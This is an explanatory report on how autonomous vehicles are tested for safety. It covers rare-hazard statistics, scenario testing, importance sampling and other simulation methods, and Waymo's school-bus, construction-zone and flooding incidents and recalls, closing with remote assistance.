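Engineers reduce the known unsafe situations by improving the system or narrowing its operational design domain (ODD). They have to discover the unknown ones first, so they test-drive the vehicle, run random simulations and analyse how the design might fail. The standard aims to make the remaining risk acceptably low. It does not require engineers to show that no unknown unsafe situations remain, because nobody could demonstrate that.

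A simple model shows how slowly engineers may discover rare hazards. If the software would mishandle 1,000 types of hazard, and a car meets each type on average once in 10 million miles, it will meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. After 10 million logged miles, the chance that a given type has not yet appeared is e^(−1), or 37%, so about 368 types are still unseen. Even if engineers have successfully fixed the software's handling of every type they have seen, a car will meet an unseen one about every 27,000 miles. If one in ten of these encounters ended in a crash, the car would crash about as often as the human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues.

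*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats the search for scenario types not yet seen as the coupon collector's problem, a standard puzzle about how many packets someone must buy to get every coupon in a series. The last few coupons take the longest to find. In the example, seeing all 1,000 types would take about 75 million miles on average, and being 95% sure of having seen them all would take about 99 million.

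That is a long distance, but a large fleet can cover it. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that real surprises may be much harder to find because they may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which many kinds of event are each extremely rare but together make up a large share of the total. The table compares the first example with one in which hazards are just as frequent overall but come in 100,000 types, each met once in a billion miles.

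| Miles logged, with every seen type fixed | Miles between unseen hazards: 1,000 types | Miles between unseen hazards: 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 27,000 | 10,100 |
| 100 million | 220 million (probably none left) | 11,100 |
| 1 billion | Practically none left | 27,000 |

If there were 100,000 types of problem, engineers would fix nearly 1,000 of them in the first 10 million miles, but the car would be only 1% less likely to meet a new one. Koopman concludes that a developer who simply drives, waits for failures and fixes them may never reach acceptable safety. The vehicle also has to recognize unfamiliar situations and respond cautiously.

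The number of types of rare hazard depends on the software as well as on the world. A car that avoids any large object in its lane doesn't need separate fixes for a sofa, a ladder and a fallen tree. If the software generalises well, one fix removes thousands of rare hazards, and the tail of rare hazards is much thinner than a list of odd events would suggest. Developers find out how well a particular system generalises by testing it in situations that its engineers did not use to build it.

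### From a pass rate to a crash rate

A vehicle that passes 999 of 1,000 scenarios has a pass rate of 99.9%, no matter how often the failed scenario occurs on the road. If the vehicle always crashes in that scenario and meets it once every 10 million miles, it crashes once in that distance. If it meets the scenario every 10,000 miles, it crashes 1,000 times as often, which is about 25 times the rate of police-recorded crashes for human drivers.

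To calculate a crash rate, an analyst needs two numbers for each scenario: f, the number of times per mile the vehicle meets it, and p, the probability that the vehicle then crashes. The crash rate is the sum of f × p over all scenarios.

In common scenarios, a vehicle's failure probability must be very low. If other cars cut in once every 10 miles, keeping the resulting crashes below one per million miles means failing in fewer than one in 100,000 cut-ins. Showing this by random sampling would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. For rare scenarios, it is harder to estimate how often the scenario occurs than how often the vehicle fails in it. Estimating the scenario's frequency within 20% takes about 96 sightings, which would require 960 million miles of recordings if it occurs once every 10 million miles.

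The sum also assumes that scenarios don't overlap. A cut-in beside roadworks in heavy rain belongs to three categories, and counting it in all three overstates the risk. This combination could also be the most dangerous case, yet tests that cover each condition only separately may miss it.

Defenders of scenario-based testing point out that f, the frequency of a conflict, can be estimated without driverless miles. Other people cause most of the conflicts in a test of evasive manoeuvres, so any car with good sensors can record how often they happen. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three is still good enough for deciding which failure to fix first. But recordings of human drivers cannot be used to estimate f for conflicts that the software causes, such as a car stopping for no visible reason on a fast road.

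### Other people, and the rest of the trip

In many tests, the other road users follow a script, so they don't react to what the vehicle does. This can make the software look worse than it is, because a scripted driver may hit a car that a real driver would have avoided, or better than it is, because a scripted driver never gets impatient with a hesitant robotaxi and pulls out to overtake it. Engineers can replace the script with a traffic model learned from real drivers, but the result then depends on how realistic that model is.

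Short tests miss errors that accumulate. If a car's estimate of its position drifts sideways by 2 centimetres per second, the estimate is off by 20 centimetres after a ten-second test, which may not matter. After 50 seconds it is off by a metre, and the car may be leaving its lane. Engineers will not find this problem with ten-second tests that each start with an accurate estimate, however many they run. Longer simulated trips do reveal it, but each run takes more computation and the simulated traffic has more time to become unrealistic.

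A scenario that starts when the hazard appears can also miss mistakes the car made earlier. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car responded very well once the child appeared, but the comparison doesn't assess whether the car was approaching too fast. NHTSA's investigation covers how the cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pickup times, including whether they keep to posted speed limits.

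### Tests the developer has already seen

A pass rate estimates performance on new cases only if the developer hasn't used the test cases to improve the system. Suppose the software fails 50 of 1,000 published scenarios, and engineers patch each failure narrowly. The score rises from 95% to 100%, but the software might still fail nearly 50 of 1,000 new scenarios drawn in the same way. This can happen without cheating, because a team that checks every release against the same set will tend to keep changes that raise the score, including some that help only on that set.

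The usual remedy is to publish the logical scenario and keep the concrete values secret. The developer then knows that the car will face cut-ins, but not at which speeds and gaps. If the car passes all 300 of a new set of randomly drawn tests, its failure rate is probably below 1%. Comparing that result with its score on the published set would also show how much of the published score came from tuning. But the hidden set becomes less secret over time, because each failure that an examiner explains to a developer reveals part of it.

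Tuning a car after a failed test also improves it on new cases if engineers correct the underlying weakness. New scenarios, such as those Waymo adds from its supervised drives, are harder to tune for in advance.

### Waymo and the school buses

A stopped school bus is one of the best-known driving situations. Texas law requires drivers to stop for its visual signals and remain stopped. Waymo's cars still repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, at first because two sensible rules conflicted.

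Waymo designed its software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. According to its recall report to NHTSA, a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After the release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo reported that the design had not caused this behaviour before the release. A test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the failure.

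Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus's extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation into an estimated 2,000 vehicles on 17 October. That month, Waymo's engineers traced a rise in such events to its cause. On 30 October the company decided not to wait for the next regular release, and on 5 November it began sending out software that prioritizes staying stopped for a bus over clearing the way.

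The Austin school district was not reassured. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of those five cars may still have had the old software. In one of the five cases, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

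Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. The company refused when it announced the recall on 5 December, saying its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall did not change how the 3,067 vehicles it covered drove, because they all already had the new software.

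Waymo's vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* gives the Austin district's count as 24 by mid-January 2026. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine cases since May 2025, according to Blad. If any of those nine happened before the August release, Waymo's explanation does not cover every case. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo met with the Austin district in December to review data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests the company was still gathering examples of how buses signal after declaring the fault fixed.

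One later event had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo approaching a school bus from the opposite direction in Austin on the clear morning of 12 January. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a prompt to remote assistance asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had stopped the car correctly before the agent gave the wrong answer. A scenario test that assumes remote staff answer correctly can't find such a failure.

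Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are, and this stop makes the claim easier to believe, though one stop is not enough to compare rates. The company also says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. With around two recorded violations a week, they would have handled roughly 99.9% of these encounters correctly, assuming the districts' bus cameras caught most of the failures. The Austin and Atlanta districts still asked Waymo to stop driving at pickup and drop-off times.

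By November 2026 nobody had established whether the problem was solved. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA announced on 9 November that it would investigate the remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles, and also look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can illegally pass a bus without receiving a citation. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January, and its preliminary account did not determine a probable cause.

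### Roadworks and floods

Similar failures occurred in construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one Waymo on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April that drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the works, had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. As with the school buses, a rule that was sensible by itself may have overridden a more important one, and tests that check each rule separately are likely to miss such conflicts.

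Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Hubbard gives the end of July, which may refer only to California. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another car tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that the one on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries.

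California's DMV saw a pattern in Waymo's incidents and found "an imminent hazard to public safety," according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, which notes that the November events came after both an earlier restriction and corrective measures. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. The Straits Times reported that on 20 November Waymo was still working on the remedy for its latest recall over closed freeway lanes.

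When a developer has no software fix for flooding, it can restrict where and when its cars drive. On 20 April, the day of the incident that led to its flood recall, Waymo narrowed its ODD, using maps and weather controls to keep cars off faster roads where and when the risk of flooding was high, according to its report to NHTSA. This was a sensible stopgap because the software no longer had to judge the water correctly, but it depended on predicting where the water would be. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quotes the company as describing the problem as specific to higher-speed roads. In May, however, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. On 18 November it paused service in San Francisco after several cars could not get through flooded streets, which is less dangerous than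 being swept away but still caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

### What defenders claim for the method

Supporters of scenario tests can argue that the tests find faults cheaply and, when engineers repeat them on every release, stop known faults from coming back. This argument doesn't require a pass to prove that a vehicle is safe. A simulation in which a bus kept its lights flashing for a minute while the car waited might well have exposed the August 2025 fault before any child was near the car. The value of such a test depends on how broadly engineers write it. A test that varied the signs, cones, lanes and traffic might prevent a car from driving between cones in California, but one that only copied the Phoenix ramp closures would do little to prevent it.

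Defenders of scenario-based testing can use statistics to estimate how often vehicles will meet hazards that nobody has listed. In 1953, the mathematician I. J. Good published a method, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. In driving, the expected rate of unseen hazards is estimated by dividing the number of hazard types seen exactly once by the miles driven. If many types have appeared only once, many more probably have yet to be seen.

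In the example with 1,000 hazard types, about 368 would have appeared exactly once after 10 million miles, giving an estimate of one unseen hazard every 27,000 miles. With 100,000 types, about 990 would have appeared once, and the estimate would be one every 10,100 miles. Both estimates are correct. The method doesn't assume how many types exist or how rare each one is, so a developer can use it to check whether its hazards have a heavy tail.

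The estimate requires someone to notice each hazard and decide which ones are of the same type. Grouping unlike events reduces the number seen only once, which makes the unseen risk look smaller. The estimate also applies only to the same software in driving like that already logged. The school bus fault arrived with a new release, so no earlier log could have contained it. Even if no hazard in 10 million miles had appeared exactly once, unseen hazards could still occur as often as once every 3.3 million miles, and the estimate would not measure how many of them could kill someone.

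## Simulation and the search for rare failures

Ten thousand simulators running in real time at 25 mph cover 6 million miles a day, more than a fleet of 100 robotaxis drives in a year. The simulated traffic can also produce situations that nobody thought to list. Engineers use this driving either to estimate how often the vehicle would crash or to find crashes they can then prevent. A method that finds crashes efficiently may give no information about how common they are.

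### What each kind of simulator tests

An ADS works in stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects, prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning chooses a path, and control steers and brakes. Simulators differ in how many of these stages they test.

| Kind of simulation | Source of the surroundings | What it exercises | Main weakness |
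|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | A recorded drive | Every stage up to control, while the car stays close to its recorded path | Other people don't react to the car |
| Reactive traffic | Models of other road users | Prediction, planning and control | Perception is perfect or has invented errors |
| Synthetic sensor data | Computer-generated camera and lidar data | The whole chain | Generated data may differ from what real sensors would record |

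Log replay starts from a real drive. But once the simulated car leaves its recorded path, the log no longer contains what its sensors would have seen. The recorded drivers also don't react to the car's new path, so Waymo had to model the other driver when it replayed takeovers.

In simulations with reactive traffic, model drivers can brake, swerve or pull out to overtake. The simulator often passes the positions of other vehicles straight to the planner. This takes much less computing than generating images, but it can't show whether the car would have seen a pedestrian.

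O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, combined reactive traffic with synthetic sensor data, using a video game engine to render the scenes. They argue that testing components separately is not enough because flaws often arise where they meet. Rendering takes a lot of computing power. A desktop computer that could run ten physics simulations at once might run only one copy of the game engine.

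### What random simulation costs

The simplest way to estimate a crash rate is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws traffic at random, with each behaviour as common as it is on the road, and counts the crashes. By the formula used earlier for road deaths, an estimate within 10% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.1)² = 384 crashes. If the car crashes once in a million miles, that takes 384 million simulated miles, or 64 days for the 10,000 simulators. For an event as rare as a fatal crash with a human driver, it takes 17 billion miles, or eight years.

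Even a simple system can be slow to test in simulation. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports about 800 million simulations of a basic driver model at an intersection. They took three weeks and produced 5,020 failures, about one in 160,000 runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the cost by making dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator than on the road, then correcting for the exaggeration. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) was an early application to automated driving. Let x stand for everything random in a run, such as the other cars' speeds and manoeuvres. If x has probability p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the simulator, the estimate from n runs is:

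crash probability ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that ended in a crash

Each run's weight is the ratio p(x)/q(x). If the simulator makes a manoeuvre 1,000 times as common as it is in reality, each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash.

Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is aggressive, and that the car crashes in 1% of aggressive cut-ins and never in ordinary ones. It then crashes in one of every million cut-ins on average. Engineers don't know this rate, but they suspect that aggressive cut-ins are the dangerous ones, so they use them in half of the simulation runs.

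| | Aggressive cut-ins | Ordinary cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Share in real traffic, p | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Share in the simulator, q | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of a crash, p/q | 0.0002 | 2 |

In 10,000 runs, the car meets about 5,000 aggressive cut-ins and crashes in 50 of them. Each crash has a weight of 0.0002, so the weighted sum is 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01. Dividing by 10,000 gives the correct crash probability of one in a million. Estimating that probability to within 10% takes about 77,000 runs instead of 384 million, about 5,000 times fewer.

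### How a precise answer can be wrong

Suppose the car also crashes in one in 100,000 ordinary cut-ins, perhaps because it misjudges a long trailer. The true crash probability is then 11 per million. The 77,000 runs include about 38,500 ordinary cut-ins, and there is a 68% chance that none of them ends in a crash. In that case the engineers still report one per million, give or take 10%, which is too low by a factor of 11. If one ordinary cut-in ends in a crash, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 27 per million.

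The method is correct on average, because occasional large overestimates balance frequent underestimates. But engineers usually run the evaluation only once, and they are more likely than not to get an underestimate. They could guard against this by looking at the ordinary runs separately. By the 3/m rule, 38,500 clean runs are compatible with 78 crashes per million.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that the usual diagnostics can miss this error. In a case that fits their theorem, one number with a standard bell-curve distribution describes the driving conditions, and the car fails when that number is above 4 or below −3. An engineer who knows only about the failures above 4 centres the simulator's distribution at 4. After 10,000 runs, the estimate will be close to 32 failures per million, with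 an apparent margin of error of about 4%. The true figure is about 1,380 per million, 44 times as high. A run below −3 would expose the mistake, but each run has only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of falling in that range.

Engineers rarely know where all the failures lie, so they often let an algorithm choose q. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, keeps the most dangerous few per cent, shifts q towards them, and repeats. On a multi-lane highway, this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain Monte Carlo. That is much smaller than the 5,000-fold gain in the cut-in example, where the engineers already knew where to look.

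An algorithm can also concentrate on the failures it finds first and miss others. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tested adaptive methods on a mathematical problem with three separate failure regions. As failures became rarer, one method missed the third region and underestimated the probability of failure. The paper proposes choosing q so that some samples still fall far from the failures already found. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives an error bound that holds for a finite number of runs. Such bounds generally loosen as the largest possible weight grows, so they are most useful when q does not badly undersample any dangerous region.

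Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper limit on the probability of failure. They train a neural network to identify a region containing every failure, even though it will also contain some safe cases, and estimate the probability of the whole region. The limit holds if any situation more extreme than a failure is also a failure. Software that fails at a gap of 31 metres but not at 25 metres would violate that assumption.

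Another technique, subset simulation, estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Engineers might first estimate how often another car comes within 10 metres, then how often it comes within 5 metres once it is within 10, and so on until contact. If there are six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, the probability of a collision is one in a million, yet no stage requires an enormous number of runs. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that involved industry practitioners, reports that companies already use similar techniques, but that scenes with many variables are a major difficulty.

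### Searching for failures without measuring their rate

A developer that only wants to find failures to fix doesn't need importance-sampling weights (p/q). In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the simulated environment and searches for the most likely way to make the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to an aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars.

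At each moment the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as an error in the measured position of another car. It loses points for improbable disturbances. If the run ends without a crash, it also loses points, and it loses more the farther away the other car stayed. Over many runs it learns to cause crashes with the most probable disturbances it can find. Lee also describes a version that looks for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't, which helps testers check whether a new software release has made anything worse.

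Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the search tends to produce crashes no car could avoid and to repeat the same type of failure. When they added knowledge about driving to the scoring, they obtained a more varied set of failures.

Most early demonstrations used simple driving models, but Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried the method on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. They compared plain Monte Carlo with adaptive stress testing and with a diffusion model, a generative network trained on the most dangerous runs.

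| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The 94.6% measures how well the algorithm had learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck would crash. In principle, engineers could estimate the crash rate by weighting each collision by p/q. But adaptive stress testing had concentrated on one pattern of errors, so other failures would almost never appear in its runs and the weighted sum would omit them. Its errors were also far less probable than those from the diffusion model. The 2,000 uneventful Monte Carlo runs are more informative about the rate. They suggest that the truck fails in fewer than 0.15% of such cut-ins under the assumed errors.

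Warner and colleagues assumed those errors rather than measuring a real sensor, setting them at a level they treat as the worst a sensor may produce. For a car 50 metres ahead and one lane over, the typical error is 2 metres along the road and about 20 centimetres across it. They reason that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe, which makes the test useful for setting sensor requirements even though it gives no crash rate for the road.

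Of the nine collisions that the diffusion model produced, four were physically unavoidable by the end and five were failures of the planner. Warner and colleagues also reduced 300 failures from adaptive stress testing to three typical error patterns and found that errors along the road mattered more than errors across it. When they moved the cut-in point by 5 metres in either direction, the trained algorithm caused a collision in every run.

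Researchers cannot easily tell whether a search has found a representative set of failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) scores a search by how many of its runs fail, how closely those failures resemble common real ones, and how much of the full variety they cover. The last two scores require a sample of the true failures, such as the 5,020 that took three weeks to collect, and one may not exist for a good commercial planner.

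### Dense reinforcement learning and the curse of rarity

Importance sampling is much harder for longer drives with many vehicles, because each run's weight is the product of the ratios for every decision by every simulated driver. Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1. The average squared weight, which largely determines how many runs are needed, is then about 20 for one driver making 300 decisions in 30 seconds, and more than 20 billion for eight such drivers.

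*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, describes a way to avoid this problem. Feng, Sun and colleagues let simulated drivers behave normally nearly all the time, so nearly every ratio is exactly 1. A neural network decides when a driver should make a dangerous move, and with what probability. Because most moments in traffic contain no information about crashes, the researchers trained the network only on the critical ones, which in their basic experiment meant discarding 99.8% of the time steps.

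That experiment was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. In plain simulation, the car crashed in about one drive in 6 million, so Feng and colleagues needed 190 million drives to estimate the rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. With the trained traffic they needed about 91,000, a 2,100-fold speed-up. For 25-kilometre trips the speed-up was about 940-fold. Estimating the rate to within 10% at 95% confidence would take about 13 times as many drives in either case.

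The researchers also put a real car into the simulated traffic. A Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove around two test tracks, a 4-kilometre highway loop and an urban course at the University of Michigan. It responded to virtual vehicles whose movements a computer synchronised with its own, so it could collide with them safely. The estimates reached the 30% margin after 156 tests on the highway and 117 on the urban course, whereas plain testing would have taken more than 20 million tests on each. This method tested the car's real steering, brakes and tyres, but it was a much weaker test of perception because virtual vehicles do not reflect light or laser pulses.

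The small number of tests is impressive, but it also limits what they can reveal. To reach that precision in 156 tests, the car must have hit virtual vehicles in roughly a sixth of them or more. A different kind of failure that the trained traffic provoked in only one test in 200 would have had about a 46% chance of never appearing. Trained traffic did underestimate the crash rate in the same study, when Feng and colleagues trained the network on data from its own current behaviour. They could compare the result with 234 million plain simulated drives, but a developer testing a much safer car would not have that comparison.

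Liu and Feng (2024) named the underlying problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Dangerous events are rare and depend on so many variables that almost all driving data contain very little information about them. Under simplifying assumptions, if one example in a million is relevant, training on all the data makes the learning signal at least a million times as noisy as training on the relevant examples alone. The problem gets worse as the car improves, because failures become rarer. Koopman was concerned with the shape of the distribution of surprises, but Liu and Feng argue that rarity causes the difficulty whether or not the distribution has a heavy tail.

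Researchers have suggested making better use of data on rare events, building software that generalises from less data, and reducing the number of dangerous situations, for example through defensive driving or roadside sensors. Only the first makes testing more efficient. The other two would make the car safer but its remaining failures harder to find.

### Crash rates from simulated traffic since 2025

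*TeraSim* (2025) applied a simulator with reactive traffic to a newer version of Autoware, giving the planner perfect information about other vehicles and traffic lights. About 6,000 simulated drives produced an estimate of 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the paper's figure for human drivers. Since perception was perfect, the crashes came from the planner, other drivers, or unrealistic behaviour by the simulated drivers. A few weeks of supervised driving would show whether the safety driver had to intervene about every 240 miles, as this estimate implies, but nobody can check an estimate of one crash in 10 million miles that way before release.

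*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent body run such tests. A vehicle would first face set scenarios of increasing difficulty, much like a driving test. It would then drive in simulated traffic, and the examiner would use importance sampling to estimate its overall crash rate. The examiner would not need to know how the software works, so companies could keep their designs secret and would find it harder to influence the test.

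The traffic test addresses one of the main objections to short scenarios, that they begin when a conflict is already under way. In a longer drive, the car can create the conflict itself, by lingering in another driver's blind spot or braking so hard that the car behind hits it. Liu and colleagues count both as failures of the driving software. How well the resulting crash rate reflects real roads depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are.

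### A rate is only as good as the simulated world

Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that on average they equal the results of plain simulation. They also hold that plain simulation can represent real-world safety because they built it entirely from recorded driving, but this is much harder to establish. O'Kelly and colleagues are more cautious and write that the probability is meaningful only insofar as road conditions and human behaviour can be estimated.

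In the cut-in example, the engineers assumed that one cut-in in 10,000 is aggressive. If the true figure is three in 10,000, the car crashes three times as often as they calculate, and more runs would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Errors like this are likely because recordings often contain only typical behaviour, as Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*. They model drivers as making imperfect decisions for understandable reasons, so their model can produce rare behaviour missing from the recordings. But how often it produces that behaviour depends on their theory of how people drive.

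The model of sensor errors can matter even more. Suppose a camera system misses a pedestrian in 1% of its images, and the car is in danger only if the system misses ten in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.01 to the tenth power, effectively zero. If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, perhaps because the pedestrian is wearing dark clothes, the chance is 0.4%. Both models have the same error rate on the first image, so an engineer who checked only single images could not tell them apart.

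Tyres and brakes are easier to model, but small differences can determine whether a car crashes. In the earlier cut-in, the model driver had 10 metres left when it began to brake and needed 8.3 metres. On a wet road that allowed braking at only 4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², it would need 12.5 metres and would crash.

### How engineers check a simulator

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same scenario on a track and in simulation. Waymo uses about 70 of these paired scenarios to test whether simulation makes its cars look safer than they are. Even if the track and simulation results had agreed in all 70, the simulator could still make the cars look too safe in about 4% of similar scenarios.

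Engineers can also compare simulated traffic with recordings. O'Kelly and colleagues trained their model drivers on video of American highways, using a technique that an earlier study had checked against the same data by comparing speeds, accelerations, lane changes, hard braking and collisions. Model drivers need to match common behaviour, but that doesn't confirm that they reproduce rare behaviour at the right frequency. Engineers can't tell from a recording with hardly any crashes whether the model drivers crash at the right rate.

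Feng and colleagues compared crash types, impact speeds and near misses in their accelerated traffic with those in plain simulation. The results matched within the precision of the tests. This is good evidence that they weighted the results correctly, but little evidence that the traffic was realistic, since both were simulated.

Known crashes provide a more independent test. Engineers can reconstruct a crash and see whether the simulator produces the same impact, or compare the overall mix of simulated crashes with police records. A company with a large driverless fleet can also predict its own crash rate and then compare the prediction with what happens on the road. This works well for minor crashes, which are plentiful. But Waymo's figures imply only three crashes involving a death or serious injury over its 271.3 million driverless miles. That result would be compatible with a prediction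 of either one such crash or eight.

### Learned world models

In traditional simulators, artists and engineers build each scene, or software reconstructs it from recordings. A learned world model is a neural network that generates the scene itself and updates it as the car moves. Waymo (2026) introduced one in February, based on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

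Engineers can control the simulated car, rearrange roads and other road users, or set the weather with a text description. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with the sensor data a Waymo car would have recorded. If the simulated car takes a different route from the original drive, reconstructed scenes tend to break down in areas the cameras didn't capture, whereas the world model fills in those areas. This removes much of the limitation of log replay, although the filled-in areas are plausible guesses about what was there.

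More importantly, Waymo can now generate events its fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This helps engineers look for failures caused by hazards missing from their logs. It doesn't give them a crash rate, because a realistic scene doesn't show how often a car will encounter that hazard. Importance sampling would also require each generated scene's probability in real traffic. The model's training videos are a poor guide to that probability because people are much more likely to film and share unusual events.

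Realistic images may still contain the wrong physics. Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely the generated lidar data match real measurements, or for how often the driving software behaves the same way in a generated scene as in the real one. Lidar is a particular concern because the model's broad knowledge comes from ordinary video, which doesn't record the distance to each surface. Water and glass reflect laser light in unusual ways, so a scene could look right to a person and still be easier for the software than the real street.

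In February, two months before the incident that led to its flood recall, Waymo published a generated scene of a flooded suburban street. Waymo has not said whether it had tested the recalled software in generated floods. If it had, either the scenes or the pass criteria were inadequate. Otherwise, the ability to generate almost any hazard didn't help because no one had chosen to test for flooding.

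## Remote assistance and failures that stop many vehicles at once

On real streets, a driverless car can request help from a remote worker when its software can't determine what to do, so its safety record partly reflects how well those workers respond. Simulations of driving software usually leave these workers out. Because the same workers serve the whole fleet, cars that drive well individually can still block a city's streets if too many need help at once.

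### How a car asks for help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff. A day later, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The companies' written replies describe how remote assistance works.

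The ADS usually starts the exchange. Aurora (2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when its trucks request advice. Waymo told the senator in its letter that its cars send requests about ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed. The requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to finding a path around an obstacle. Software routes each one to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of request.

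At Zoox, the helper can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, along with the car's planned next move, and then answers a question or suggests a path. At May Mobility, a helper can also approve a manoeuvre the car proposes that may go beyond its pre-approved behaviour.

The ADS makes the final decision on whether to follow remote advice. Waymo describes a car that received a suggested route, detected a cyclist about to enter it, and waited until the road was clear. This safeguard works less well for questions of fact. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but if it needs help to determine whether a school bus has its signals on, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. A Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026 after accepting such an answer.

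*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the Austin case as evidence against the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence, which Waymo's overseas staff do not need. But the agent worked in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain the mistake.

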